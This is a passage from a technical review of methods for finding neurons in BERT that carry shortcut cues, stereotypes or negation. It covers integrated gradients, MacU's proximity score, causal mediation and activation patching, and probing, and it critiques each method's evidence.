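That matters for large models, where the integral takes a lot of compute. Onami, Ma and colleagues (2026) use gradient times activation for this reason in *Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning*. When they zeroed the top 0.5% of neurons for a task, accuracy on it usually fell to nearly zero, while zeroing the same number of random neurons reduced it far less. In two of their seven models, however, the neurons found for one task were also indispensable for nearly all the others, so a high score on a task does not show that a neuron is specific to it.

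In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) applied integrated gradients to the feed-forward neurons of BERT-base. They gave the model a sentence with a blank, such as "The capital of Ireland is __", and used the probability of the correct answer as the output. They scored neurons at the position of the blank, raising each activation from zero to its actual value in 20 steps, and kept those with at least a fifth of the highest score. Some of these neurons might respond to the wording rather than the fact, so they repeated the search with differently worded prompts and kept only the neurons that turned up for most of them, which they called knowledge neurons.

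Their formula varies one neuron at a time, but their running time suggests that they varied all the neurons in a layer together. They report 13.3 seconds for a fact with nine prompts. Varying the 36,864 neurons separately would take about 6.6 million gradient computations, which would mean about half a million per second. Varying one layer at a time would take 2,160.

As a baseline, Dai and colleagues also ranked neurons by activation alone. They adjusted the required share of prompts separately for each method so that both would keep two to five neurons per fact. The resulting averages, 4.13 for integrated gradients and 3.96 for the baseline, are therefore similar by design, and the informative differences are in what the neurons do:

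- **Overlap.** Facts about different relations, such as capitals and birthplaces, shared 0.09 neurons on average with integrated gradients and 1.92 with the baseline.
- **Zeroing.** This lowered the probability of the correct answer by 29.03% for knowledge neurons and by 1.47% for baseline neurons.
- **Doubling the activation.** This raised the probability by 31.17% for knowledge neurons and lowered it by 1.27% for baseline neurons.

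The baseline evidently picks neurons that are active on almost any text. Integrated gradients selects neurons for something very close to the effect of zeroing them, so the zeroing result is weaker evidence than it looks. A more independent test used sentences collected from the web. Knowledge neurons had an average activation of 0.485 on sentences that mentioned both parts of the fact, such as Ireland and Dublin, and 0.019 on sentences that mentioned only the first.

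For questions about bias, the probability of a single answer is the wrong output to explain. A neuron that raises the probability of both "male" and "female" scores highly for each but favours neither. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Devil Is in the Neurons*, therefore took the gradient of the gap between two answers. Their prompts describe a person with an adjective and leave the social group blank, as in "The Gender of this lonely person is __". For groups d₁ and d₂, the integrated gap gradient of a neuron is

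score = z̄ ∫₀¹ ∂| P(d₁ | αz̄) − P(d₂ | αz̄) | / ∂z dα.

A neuron that raises both probabilities equally now scores zero. A neuron that turns a 0.3 gap in favour of one group into an equal gap in favour of the other also scores zero, a side effect of taking the absolute value. The average number of neurons found in BERT ranged from 1.09 for gender to 14.57 for ethnicity.

Liu and colleagues compared two ways of choosing neurons to zero. Before any editing, BERT preferred the stereotyped sentence in 56.93% of test cases, where 50% would mean no preference. Zeroing the neurons with high gap scores reduced this to 52.78%, while BERT's preference for meaningful sentences over nonsensical ones fell only from 87.29% to 86.64%. Zeroing every neuron that ordinary integrated gradients linked to either group brought the stereotype figure down to 51.01%, but the preference for meaningful sentences fell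 to 31.47%. The second set may have been larger, which would explain part of that drop. Even so, the comparison shows that the choice of output used to score neurons matters a great deal. For a shortcut cue, the corresponding output would be the gap between a label's probability with the cue and without it.

The method of Dai and colleagues is still in use. Voria, Openja and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Stereotypes in Pre-trained Transformers*, applied it to 1,018 stereotypes, with ten prompts for each, in four versions of BERT. These are the average numbers of neurons per stereotype:

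| Model | Integrated gradients | Activation baseline |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, cased | 2.49 | 41.47 |
| BERT-base, uncased | 2.05 | 54.58 |
| BERT-large, cased | 1.88 | 88.41 |
| BERT-large, uncased | 1.28 | 5.42 |

Voria and colleagues also fine-tuned BERT-large for four classification tasks. In these models, integrated gradients found 3.74 to 4.92 neurons and the baseline found 84.62 to 92.87. They conclude that stereotypes sit in small, distinct sets of neurons, but the counts are weak evidence for this. A cut-off at a fixed fraction of the top score keeps few neurons if one score is far above the rest and many if the scores are close together. Dai and colleagues matched the two methods, but Voria and colleagues do not report doing so. Zeroing the neurons was also not very selective in some models. In uncased BERT-base, perplexity, which measures how badly the model predicts the missing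 word, rose by a ratio of 2.34 on the targeted stereotypes and 2.03 on unrelated ones.

### MacU's proximity score

Sun and colleagues modelled MacU on a method for finding neurons that hold private information, which Wu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *DEPN*, had built on knowledge neurons. All the scores so far explain a probability. MacU instead explains how well the words that the classifier attends to match a word list. Sun and colleagues chose this because explaining the classifier's performance would require a dataset free of shortcuts, which is hard to build. The score takes four steps:

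1. **Collect the top tokens.** Run the classifier on a set of texts and record the attention score of each token, a weight for how much the network draws on that token. The K tokens with the highest scores form the set C.
2. **Choose a list.** Take the word list G for the label that the classifier predicts. Use the causal list to find causal-cue neurons and the shortcut list to find shortcut neurons. Nothing else differs between the two searches.
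3. **Compute the proximity of C and G.** This is the share of top tokens that are on the list plus the average attention score of those tokens:

   proximity = |C ∩ G| / |C| + (total attention of the tokens in C ∩ G) / |C ∩ G|

4. **Integrate.** Raise the neuron from zero to its actual value z̄ and add up the gradient of the proximity:

   score = ∫₀¹ ∂proximity(αz̄) / ∂z dα

For example, suppose the classifier predicts "positive" for the sentence "She is happy in a beautiful film". "Happy" and "beautiful" are on the causal list for that label, and "she", "is" and "a" are on the shortcut list as irrelevant words. Let K be 3, and suppose that raising one neuron changes the attention scores (invented here) as follows.

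| Neuron's value | Top three tokens | Proximity to causal list | Proximity to shortcut list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | happy 0.25, beautiful 0.22, film 0.18 | 2/3 + 0.235 = 0.90 | 0/3 + 0/0 |
| Half | happy 0.24, beautiful 0.20, a 0.19 | 2/3 + 0.22 = 0.89 | 1/3 + 0.19 = 0.52 |
| Full | a 0.26, happy 0.22, is 0.18 | 1/3 + 0.22 = 0.55 | 2/3 + 0.22 = 0.89 |

The neuron draws attention away from "happy" and "beautiful" and towards "a" and "is". Its proximity to the causal list falls by 0.35, and its proximity to the shortcut list rises by 0.89 if we count the undefined 0/0 as zero. The method is meant to label such a neuron a shortcut neuron.

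### What the formula computes

Applied as written, the formula misses most of that rise. The share of top tokens on the list can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, so its gradient is zero between jumps and undefined at them. Suppose the attention scores in the example change evenly between the three settings. "A" enters the top three with a score of about 0.17, which rises to 0.22 before "is" also enters. The average attention of the two then rises from 0.19 to 0.22. The gradients capture only these gradual increases, which add up to about 0.08 out of a total rise of 0.89. With a large set of texts, the jumps are smaller and more frequent, but the share's gradient between them is still zero.

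The average attention is also flawed, because it can fall when the classifier attends to more of the list. When "is" joins "a", the average drops from 0.22 to 0.19 because "is" has a lower score.

Sun and colleagues may have avoided gradients by recomputing the proximity at each setting and taking differences. Those differences add up to the proximity at the neuron's full value minus the proximity at zero, so the steps in between would be unnecessary. Running the classifier once per neuron on each of their 20,000 SNLI training pairs would also take about 737 million runs, yet they report 1.91 hours for all of MacU on a single graphics card. They must have used far fewer texts or relied on gradients after all. They do not say which, and they give no link to code. They also leave out the number of steps K, the layer from which the attention scores come, and the cut-off above which a neuron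 counts as located.

A smooth measure, such as the total attention on all the words in the list, would avoid the difficulty. This total doesn't depend on a top-K cutoff, and it changes continuously as long as the predicted label stays the same.

MacU's formula also lacks the factor z̄ in front of the integral. Even with a perfectly smooth proximity, the result would be

score = [ proximity(z̄) − proximity(0) ] / z̄,

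the effect per unit of activation instead of the whole effect. This can reverse a ranking. Suppose zeroing one neuron, with an activation of 4, changes the proximity by 0.40, and zeroing another, with an activation of 0.05, changes it by 0.01. Without the factor, the first scores 0.10 and the second 0.20. Activations in BERT can also be slightly negative, and for a negative activation the score has the wrong sign.

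Dhamdhere and colleagues saw the effect of such an omission when they tested conductance alongside an earlier score that lacks two scaling factors. In the sentiment network, the earlier score's average correlation with the effect of removing a unit was −0.43, so units with high scores tended to have effects in the opposite direction. They attribute this to one of the missing factors, which was mostly negative. That factor came from the word vectors and not from the neuron, so the size of the error in MacU could be quite different. The omission in MacU may also be a misprint, since Dai and colleagues and Wu and colleagues both include the missing factor.

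It is also unclear whether MacU scales a neuron's activation, which differs from text to text, or its weights, which are the same for all texts. Sun and colleagues call z̄ the neuron's value, which suggests an activation, but elsewhere they write of changing a neuron's parameters, which suggests weights. The loose wording may come from Wu and colleagues, who write of setting "the parameters (activation values)" to zero.

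The ambiguity may be harmless for the integration path. Halving the activation on every text has the same effect as halving the neuron's outgoing weights, since only their product reaches the layer's output. Halving the incoming weights has a different effect because the activation function is not linear. The distinction matters more for editing, where someone has to decide what to change.

In each of BERT's layers, attention comes before the feed-forward part. If MacU uses ordinary attention weights, a feed-forward neuron can affect only the weights in later layers, so a neuron in layer 12, the last, can't affect any. Raising its activation might change the predicted label, and therefore which word list is used, but that is another jump with no gradient, so its score should be exactly zero. If the weights come from an earlier layer, feed-forward neurons in that layer and all later ones should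 also score zero. Sun and colleagues nevertheless report that most of the neurons they located are in layers 8 to 12. Perhaps few of these are in layer 12, or perhaps MacU's attention scores aren't ordinary attention weights.

### Is attention an explanation?

Even if the formula were flawless, it would identify the neurons that steer attention towards listed words. Those neurons are responsible for a shortcut only if the words that receive the most attention are also the ones that determine the prediction.

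In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) argued that attention weights often do not explain a model's predictions. They trained models with attention on a range of language tasks and compared each word's attention weight with two other measures of its importance: the gradient and, as *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) describes it, the change in the output after deleting the word. Attention did not correlate consistently with either. They then replaced the attention weights, either by shuffling them or by searching for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while keeping the output similar. They found that very different weights could produce equivalent predictions.

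Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected to the second test. Jain and Wallace had detached the attention weights from the parameters that compute them and treated each weight as if it could vary freely, which it can't in a trained model. The model's own weights may still be informative even when other weights would give the same answer.

This objection helps MacU only a little. MacU changes a neuron and lets the network compute its own attention weights, so the parameters still determine them. But MacU also uses attention to rank words by importance. Jain and Wallace's first test found that attention agreed little with other measures of importance, and the objection does not apply there because that test did not replace any attention weights.

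Sundararajan and colleagues had already warned that attention is only one route by which a word can influence a network's output. BERT gives further reason for doubt, because after a few layers the vector at "is" also contains information from "happy" and "beautiful". A classifier that attends strongly to "is" in layer 10 may therefore be using the sentiment of the whole sentence. MacU would count this as attention to an irrelevant word, and would class a neuron that strengthens that attention as a shortcut neuron.

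Sun and colleagues concede that attention weights may have no stable causal relation to predictions. They used the weights because they are fast to compute and easy to obtain, and they say they intend to develop a more reliable method.

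## Scoring neurons by replacing their activations

Integrated gradients usually compares a neuron's actual activation with zero. A more direct test is to give the neuron the activation it would have if the cue were present, change nothing else, and measure how the prediction changes. The score then reflects how much the cue changes the neuron's activation, rather than the whole activation. Causal mediation analysis is based on this idea, and Sae Lim and colleagues used it to look for the neurons behind the word-overlap shortcut.

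### Direct and indirect effects

A cue can affect the classifier's output by changing a neuron's activation, and also by routes that bypass the neuron. Causal mediation analysis separates these two effects.

*Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013; first published in 2001) defines the two parts with a medical example. A drug gives some patients a headache, for which they take aspirin, and the aspirin also affects the disease. The natural direct effect is what the drug would do if all patients took only as much aspirin as they would without the drug. The natural indirect effect is the effect of withholding the drug but giving patients the aspirin they would have taken because of it. Doctors can't normally measure either effect in a single patient, who is either on the drug or not. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann et al., 2020) brought the method to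 language models, where researchers can measure both effects because they can run the same sentence under any conditions.

In a hypothetical example, a classifier processes two versions of a sentence pair, one with high word overlap and one without. A researcher can set one neuron's activation to its value from either version.

| Version of the text | Neuron's value taken from | Probability of "entailment" |
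|---|---|---|
| Without overlap | Version without overlap | 0.30 |
| With overlap | Version with overlap | 0.75 |
| Without overlap | Version with overlap | 0.36 |
| With overlap | Version without overlap | 0.60 |

The total effect of the cue is 0.75 − 0.30 = 0.45. The indirect effect through this neuron is 0.36 − 0.30 = 0.06, and the direct effect is 0.60 − 0.30 = 0.30. These add up to only 0.36 because, in this example, the neuron matters more when the rest of the network is also responding to overlap. Removing the neuron's signal from the high-overlap text lowers the probability by 0.15, while adding it to the other text raises the probability by only 0.06. Pearl proves that the total effect always equals the direct effect minus the indirect effect of the reverse change, here 0.30 − (−0.15). Adding and removing the signal change the probability by the same amount only in special cases,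 such as a linear system.

Replacing activations in this way is commonly called activation patching. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain what each test can miss. If a later part of the network responds only when two neurons are both active, inserting either one alone does nothing, but removing either one has an effect. If the two neurons are interchangeable, inserting either one has an effect, but removing either one alone does nothing. Sae Lim and colleagues score neurons only by insertion, so their search can miss neurons that pass on the cue only in combination.

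They take their formula from Vig and colleagues, who measure the effect as a proportion:

NIE = average over inputs u of [ y(u, z\*) / y(u, z) − 1 ]

Here y is the output, z is the neuron's activation on input u, and z\* is its activation with the cue. In the example above, the score is 0.36/0.30 − 1 = 0.20. Because the score is a proportion, it gives a lot of weight to inputs on which y starts small. A rise from 0.01 to 0.03 scores 2.0, while a rise from 0.50 to 0.70 scores 0.4.

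### Where the text can be edited

Vig and colleagues studied gender stereotypes in GPT-2, a model that predicts the next word. After "The nurse said that", the model assigned a probability of 3.1% to "he" and 22.4% to "she", a he-to-she ratio of 0.14. When they replaced "nurse" with "man", the ratio rose to 13.1. To score a neuron, they kept "nurse" in the prompt but replaced the neuron's activation with the one it had on "man". They repeated this with 2,873 prompts built from 17 templates and 169 professions. In the small GPT-2, replacing the activations of the top 4% of neurons matched the effect of replacing all of them.

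But the scores of single neurons in that model added up to only 4.0, while replacing all the neurons together had an effect of 112.3. Vig and colleagues conclude that neurons reinforce one another. Some of the gap may come from measuring the effect as a change in a ratio. If ten neurons each multiplied the ratio by 1.6, each would score 0.6, for a sum of 6, but together they would multiply it by about 110 and score 109. Neurons that contribute independently can therefore look as if they reinforce one another. Either way, adding up single-neuron scores doesn't show how much of a cue's influence a group of neurons carries.

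Da, Bossa and colleagues (2024), in *Reducing Bias in Sentiment Analysis Models Through Causal Mediation Analysis*, applied the method to BERT models fine-tuned for sentiment. They swapped gendered words, such as "the boy" for "the girl", which should not affect the sentiment. This gave 493 sentence pairs from SST-2, and they made a larger set from Amazon product reviews. They scored 9,216 neurons, the 768 coordinates of the CLS vector after each of the 12 layers. The strongest effects were in the last four layers of the SST-2 model and the last three of the Amazon model. They averaged the absolute change in output, which stops positive and negative effects from cancelling out but doesn't show the direction in which a neuron shifts the prediction.

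### An average in place of an edit

Swapping a word works for gender but not for word overlap. Sae Lim and colleagues give the example of the premise "A black race car starts up in front of a crowd of people" and the hypothesis "A man is driving down a lonely road". No simple substitution makes these sentences share most of their words while leaving the rest of the example intact.

They therefore created the cue inside the network. From the MNLI validation data, they took pairs whose word overlap was above the 95th percentile and sampled them so that the three labels were equally represented, which left 115 pairs. They ran BERT-base on these pairs and used each neuron's average activation at the CLS position as its z\* in the formula. They then replaced one neuron's activation at a time with its z\* while the classifier processed ordinary pairs, and recorded the change in output. They define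 y as the classification output but don't say which label it refers to, though "entailment" would be the natural choice for overlap.

The search covered 82,944 neurons, or 6,912 per layer. The per-layer count is consistent with 3,072 feed-forward neurons plus five vectors of 768 values each, presumably the inputs and outputs of attention and the output of the feed-forward part.

They treated two other tasks in the same way:

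- **Fact verification** (the FEVER dataset) asks whether evidence supports or refutes a claim. The cue was wording in the claim that tends to go with "supports". They averaged over 69 claims that had no negation and at least two of the 50 most telling word pairs.
- **Paraphrase identification** (QQP, pairs of questions from the site Quora) asks whether two questions mean the same. The cue was again word overlap, averaged over 64 pairs.

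In all three tasks, the neurons with the largest effects were concentrated in the last two layers, a narrower band than Sun and colleagues report for MacU. Three methods that discourage shortcuts during training reduced the effects somewhat but left the pattern across layers much the same. Sae Lim and colleagues also replaced the activations of increasingly large groups of neurons with the average, starting with the highest-scoring neurons. The effect levelled off at around 10,000 neurons, about 12% of the total, so the influence of overlap is concentrated in a minority of neurons, though more than a handful.

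Balancing the 115 pairs by their correct labels keeps entailment pairs from dominating the average. But a classifier with this shortcut will still predict "entailment" for many of the neutral and contradictory pairs, so the averaged activations near the output reflect a prediction of entailment as well as high overlap. A neuron that raises the entailment score for any reason could therefore get a high score, especially in the last layers.

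As a control, Sae Lim and colleagues made a second average from pairs with overlap below the 5th percentile. Inserting it had less effect on the top neurons than inserting the high-overlap average, so not just any average would have produced the same scores. The top neurons could still be general entailment neurons, though, because the classifier presumably predicts entailment less often on low-overlap pairs.

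### Zeroing the highest-scoring neurons

If the scores are right, zeroing the top neurons should make the classifier rely less on word overlap. Sae Lim and colleagues zeroed the 700 highest-scoring neurons, 0.8% of the total, and scaled up the others slightly to compensate. Accuracy on HANS, where word overlap is misleading in half the pairs, rose from 59.35% to 64.05%. Accuracy on the mismatched MNLI test set fell from 82.62% to 80.87%. Zeroing random neurons instead gave 59.27% and 82.65%, almost the same as zeroing none. All the main results are averages over five training runs, which matters because HANS scores vary a lot between copies of a model.

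The comparison with random neurons shows that the scores pick out neurons that affect predictions. It is weaker evidence that those neurons are specific to overlap, since most random neurons probably have little effect on anything. A stricter control would zero 700 neurons that affect the output just as strongly but are unrelated to overlap.

The number 700 was a compromise. Sae Lim and colleagues decided to accept a drop in accuracy on the MNLI validation data to no lower than 80%, and did not use HANS to make the choice. Here are some of the results for other numbers:

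| Neurons zeroed | MNLI accuracy (%) | HANS accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82.62 | 59.35 |
| 100 | 82.04 | 61.39 |
| 700 | 80.87 | 64.05 |
| 1,500 | 76.56 | 65.54 |
| 2,500 | 69.39 | 59.55 |
| 10,000 | 43.08 | 50.72 |

It takes about 10,000 neurons to reproduce the cue's full effect, but zeroing them nearly destroys the classifier. Either many of these neurons also have other functions, or a network can't lose that many neurons of any kind. Zeroing 10,000 random neurons would help distinguish these explanations, but Sae Lim and colleagues don't report that test.

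They also tried a gentler edit called gradient unlearning, which retrains only the weights that feed into the 700 neurons instead of zeroing the neurons. They updated these weights to increase the classifier's error on examples that it got wrong and that a simple model using only the shortcut cues got right. HANS accuracy rose to 62.35%, and MNLI accuracy fell only to 81.68%. HANS accuracy was 59.86% with randomly chosen neurons and 59.34% with randomly chosen examples.

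### How much of the gain is a move away from "entailment"?

BERT usually errs on HANS by predicting "entailment" too often. Any edit that made it less likely to predict "entailment", regardless of the input, would correct some of these mistakes without changing how it uses word overlap. The results for each label help show whether that happened.

| Rule tested by HANS | Correct label | Original (%) | 700 neurons zeroed (%) | Gradient unlearning (%) |
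|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared words | Entailment | 95.01 | 85.53 | 92.56 |
| Shared words | Non-entailment | 42.64 | 59.56 | 51.61 |
| Unbroken stretch | Entailment | 99.67 | 94.98 | 99.21 |
| Unbroken stretch | Non-entailment | 7.60 | 18.76 | 11.67 |
| Complete clause | Entailment | 99.65 | 95.72 | 98.98 |
| Complete clause | Non-entailment | 11.50 | 29.72 | 20.05 |

On average, zeroing raised accuracy by 15.4 points on pairs whose correct label is non-entailment and lowered it by 6.0 points on pairs whose correct label is entailment. The share of all HANS pairs that the classifier labelled "entailment" fell from 89% to 78%. The classifier moved away from entailment in general, but not indiscriminately. If it had switched "entailment" predictions at random, a gain of 15.4 points on the non-entailment pairs would have come with a loss of about 19 points on the entailment pairs.

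A uniform shift, meaning a constant subtracted from the entailment score on every input, could still explain the pattern. The least certain predictions would switch first, and if BERT is less certain when it is wrong, most of the switches would be corrections. The gentler edit looks more selective, since it gained 7.2 points on non-entailment and lost only 1.2 on entailment, but a smaller uniform shift would probably look more selective too, for the same reason. The missing comparison is the accuracy of the unedited classifier when its entailment score is lowered until it labels 78% of HANS pairs as entailment.

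The other test sets also point to a general shift. On MNLI, the average gap in accuracy between entailment and the other two labels grew from 1.33 to 9.01 points after zeroing. Sae Lim and colleagues report only the size of this gap, but it would grow if the models predicted entailment less often. For paraphrases, they used PAWS, a challenge set of sentence pairs with high word overlap. The average F1 of the two labels, a score that combines missed cases and false alarms, rose from 31.93 to 39.08. However, in all three models that had already been trained against shortcuts, zeroing widened the gap between the labels. They explain that scores improved sharply for "not a paraphrase" and not at all for "paraphrase". So, at least in those models, zeroing mostly made the classifier predict "paraphrase" less often.

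A good part of the HANS gain is probably a general shift, though the published figures don't allow a precise estimate. Even after zeroing, the classifier gets fewer than one in five of the misleading "unbroken stretch" pairs right, so most of the shortcut remains.

Fact verification gave the weakest results. Zeroing lowered accuracy on the ordinary FEVER test set from 85.14% to 83.07%, and on the two challenge sets from 54.81% to 53.64% and from 61.52% to 60.51%. Gradient unlearning also lowered all three. Sae Lim and colleagues got small gains only when they combined zeroing with training methods that discourage shortcuts, for example from 54.92% to 55.84%. They suspect that good examples of the cue are harder to find for this task. That is plausible, because claims with different telltale phrases may produce quite different activations, and an average over them may not represent any one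 cue well. Training against shortcuts also achieved little on FEVER, so the difficulty isn't unique to this method.

### Negation as a causal cue

We can apply the same test to a cue that actually affects the label. In *Probing for Neurons that Encode and Exploit Negation in BERT*, Ross, Sullivan and Seltzer looked for single neurons that carry the effect of a negation in an MNLI premise. This is an undated paper for a Harvard course, so it deserves less weight than the published studies. Its design is still useful because it uses matched sentences instead of an average.

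They took 6,341 MNLI pairs without a negation in the premise and negated the first verb automatically. For example, "Dozens of additional militants arrived on later flights" became "Dozens of additional militants did not arrive on later flights". They left the hypothesis, "The blockade stopped militants from arriving by aircraft", unchanged. A competent reader would often change the label after such an edit, which makes negation a causal cue in many of these pairs.

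Ross and colleagues fine-tuned BERT to choose between "entailment" and "not entailment". They trained one version without neutral pairs and another with those pairs labeled "not entailment". They then copied one neuron's activation at a time from the run on the negated input into the run on the original input, at three places near the top of the network. They also compared activations across four groups of inputs, split by whether the input was negated and whether the model predicted entailment, to separate neurons that respond to negation from those that respond to the predicted label.

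Negation had a clear overall effect, switching 57.8% of "entailment" predictions in the first model and 65.5% in the second. But each neuron's indirect effect was close to zero, and none of the neurons that Ross and colleagues examined for correlation responded to negation without also responding to the predicted label. They conclude that by this stage the information is spread over many neurons, and that individual negation neurons, if there are any, must be in earlier layers.

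The result is less decisive for the second model, where negation switched about 21% of all pairs away from "entailment" and about 22% towards it. They averaged positive and negative changes together, so a neuron with a strong effect in both directions could have an average near zero. In the first model, about 31% of pairs switched away and 6% towards, so cancellation is a weaker explanation there.

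Ross and colleagues looked for one outstanding neuron, while Sae Lim and colleagues ranked tens of thousands and zeroed hundreds, so their results don't show that BERT concentrates shortcuts in a few neurons and spreads causal cues over many. The search for a single neuron could have missed an effect spread over 700. Ross and colleagues also report no new labels for the negated pairs, so their results mix prediction changes that follow the meaning with those that follow the shortcut from negation to contradiction. Later work has had more success in larger models. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) uses related interventions to identify neurons that suppress the original answer when a question contains a negation.

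### The cost of using an average

An averaged activation may be a value that the neuron never takes on real text. If a neuron has an activation of 1 on half of the high-overlap pairs and 0 on the other half, the average is 0.5. Replacing one neuron at a time can also create unnatural combinations, because neurons that normally change together no longer do. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, prove that for almost any shape of the set of natural activations, enough replacements of single coordinates will produce combinations outside that set. They argue that this is harmless if the difference doesn't affect later layers, but can mislead if it activates a part of the network that natural inputs would leave inactive. A neuron could then get a high indirect effect through a route that the classifier never uses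 on real text.

An alternative is to take the replacement activations from real texts. Blicharz and Grunwald (2026) did this in *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT*, which studies how BERT's CLS vectors distinguish AI-written text from human writing. They replaced the values of 53 to 92 selected neurons with values from another text in the same domain, such as news or reviews. Putting AI-text values into human texts changed between 1.07% and 8.15% of predictions, depending on which AI system had written the text. These rates were at least about ten times those for equally large random sets of neurons. But the replaced values went straight into a separate linear classifier, so no later layer of BERT processed the unusual combinations of values.

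Real texts also have a drawback for a cue like overlap, because inserting the activations from a high-overlap pair brings in its topic, length and style too. Averaging over 115 pairs removes most of this. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend using inputs that differ only in the property of interest, which would avoid both problems. Such matched inputs are easier to make now than when Sae Lim and colleagues did their work. For example, GPT-4o rewrote MNLI pairs for UNMASK so that they shared fewer words. Each original and its rewrite could supply the two activations to swap, with no need for averaging.

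Even with better pairs, the method can't discover new shortcuts. Sae Lim and colleagues acknowledge that someone has to name the cue before the search can start.

They also searched only for shortcut neurons and not for neurons that carry a causal cue, so we don't know how many of the 700 neurons both searches would have found. The loss of 1.75 points on MNLI doesn't settle this. Some of it may come from damage to the classifier's use of real evidence, but overlap usually points to the right label on MNLI, so relying on it less would lower accuracy there anyway.

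## Scoring neurons by how their activations vary with cues and errors

Recording activations and comparing them across texts takes the least computation of any way to look for shortcut neurons. One pass of the data through the classifier gives every neuron's activation, with no need to compute gradients or replace activations. A researcher can then look for neurons whose activations differ between texts with and without a cue, or between examples that the classifier gets right and wrong. Either comparison shows only that a neuron's activations are correlated with the cue or with the errors.

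### Probing for a cue

A probe is a small classifier that predicts some property of a text from a network's activations, while the network itself stays fixed. For a cue, a linear probe computes

p(cue present) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₁z₁ + … + w_d z_d + b)),

where z₁ to z_d are the activations, and training the probe sets the weights w and the constant b. If the probe does well on new texts, the activations contain information about the cue.

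In *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, Mendelson and Belinkov (2021) probed BERT's CLS vector for negation words and word overlap. One probe predicted whether all the words of an MNLI hypothesis also occur in the premise, on data where guessing is 50% accurate. Its accuracy was 59.7% on a BERT with random weights, 77.4% on the pre-trained model and 88.8% after fine-tuning, so fine-tuning made overlap easier to detect from the vector.

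They then probed eight models trained with methods that discourage shortcuts. The best of these got 75.3% of the misleading overlap pairs in HANS right, compared with 38.9% for ordinary fine-tuning. But the probe's accuracy rose for all eight models, reaching 93.6% on that one. *Feature-Level Debiased Natural Language Understanding* (2022) reports the same pattern for most such methods, though its own method makes several shortcut cues harder to extract. The pattern may arise because a classifier has to detect overlap to discount it. Whatever the reason, a search for neurons that encode overlap could give its clearest results in the classifiers that depend on overlap least.

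### From a probe to a ranking of neurons

Researchers usually rank neurons by the absolute size of their weights in a probe. This ranking depends on the scale of the activations unless the researcher standardises them first, because a neuron whose activations are ten times smaller than another's needs ten times the weight to contribute as much. The ranking can also mislead when two neurons carry the same signal, because the probe may split the weight between them or give it all to one.

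Blicharz and Grunwald's study of AI-written text shows how much the second weakness can matter. They chose neurons by training probes with a penalty that pushes most weights to exactly zero. Of the 9,216 coordinates of BERT's CLS vectors, 45 to 62 kept a non-zero weight in at least 80% of repeated fits, depending on which AI system had written the text. A probe restricted to these neurons was 86.5% to 97.2% accurate, not far below one that used all the neurons. Yet when they set the selected neurons to their average values, the full probe lost at most 0.11 percentage points of accuracy for five of the six AI systems, and 1.06 points for the sixth. The other neurons therefore carried nearly all the same information.

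Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, compared three rankings of the 768 coordinates of word vectors in a multilingual BERT. The properties were grammatical, such as tense and gender, and they tested 156 combinations of property, language and layer. The first ranking used the weights of a linear probe. The second came from a probe that assumes each neuron's activations follow a bell curve and adds the most useful neuron at each step. The third needs no probe. For a property with two values, it scores neuron i by

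r_i = | average activation with value 1 − average activation with value 2 |.

Researchers had usually judged a ranking of neurons by training a probe on the top neurons and measuring the probe's accuracy. Antverg and Belinkov found that this mixes up the quality of the ranking with the quality of the probe. In about half of the combinations, one type of probe did better with a random or even a reversed ranking than the other type did with its own best ranking. The bell-curve probe was often more accurate, partly because it memorised which words had which label. Antverg and Belinkov detected this memorisation by giving words random labels and checking how well each probe learned them.

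To test whether the model uses the top neurons, Antverg and Belinkov changed them and looked at the word the model then predicted. In most combinations, they could zero 200 to 400 of the 768 neurons without affecting the output. Shifting neurons towards their average for the other value had more effect. In layer 2, shifting the top 50 neurons for Spanish gender, as ranked by r, turned 37% of predictions into the same word with a different gender, while zeroing those neurons never did.

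The ranking by r did worst in the probing tests but usually best in these edits, although it also caused more unrelated errors. For grammatical number in Spanish, editing the top 80 neurons by r in layer 12 changed 40% of predictions as intended, while editing the top 150 by the linear probe's ranking changed 23%. Part of this advantage comes from the edit itself, which moves each neuron by a multiple of the difference that r measures, so the neurons that r ranks highest get the largest shifts. The experiment still shows that a neuron's usefulness to a probe poorly predicts its usefulness to the model.

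### Label information throughout the last layer

Fine-tuned classifiers add a further difficulty, which an early study of BERT's CLS vector makes clear. Matton and de Oliveira (2019), in *Emergent Properties of Finetuned Language Representation Models*, looked for "salient neurons", single coordinates of the final CLS vector that are enough to classify a text. These are their accuracies on IMDB reviews and on AG News, which has four news topics:

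| Coordinates used | IMDB, pre-trained (%) | IMDB, fine-tuned (%) | AG News, fine-tuned (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best one | 67.0 | 93.7 | 83.6 |
| Best five | 77.4 | 93.8 | 94.3 |
| All 768 | 88.0 | 93.7 | 94.7 |

After fine-tuning on IMDB, a single coordinate predicted sentiment as well as all 768 together. About 7% of the coordinates, or roughly 50, were more than 93% accurate on their own, so fine-tuning had copied the sentiment label into many coordinates.

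Any cue that correlates with a label will therefore also correlate with dozens of these neurons. If "romantic" is more common in positive reviews, every neuron that encodes "positive" will be more active on reviews containing the word, even if the classifier doesn't use the word. One precaution is to compare only texts with the same correct label. Mendelson and Belinkov did this and found the same trends within each label, so the label alone did not explain their probes' results.

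In *How to Generalize the Detection of AI-Generated Text*, Borile and Abrate (2025) took a similar precaution when searching for neurons. They fine-tuned BERT to detect AI-written student essays and looked for feed-forward neurons that encoded the essay topic instead. Their activation score measures how well a neuron's activation on topic keywords predicts the topic. They kept only neurons that scored highly on both human-written and AI-written essays, so that authorship alone could not explain the score.

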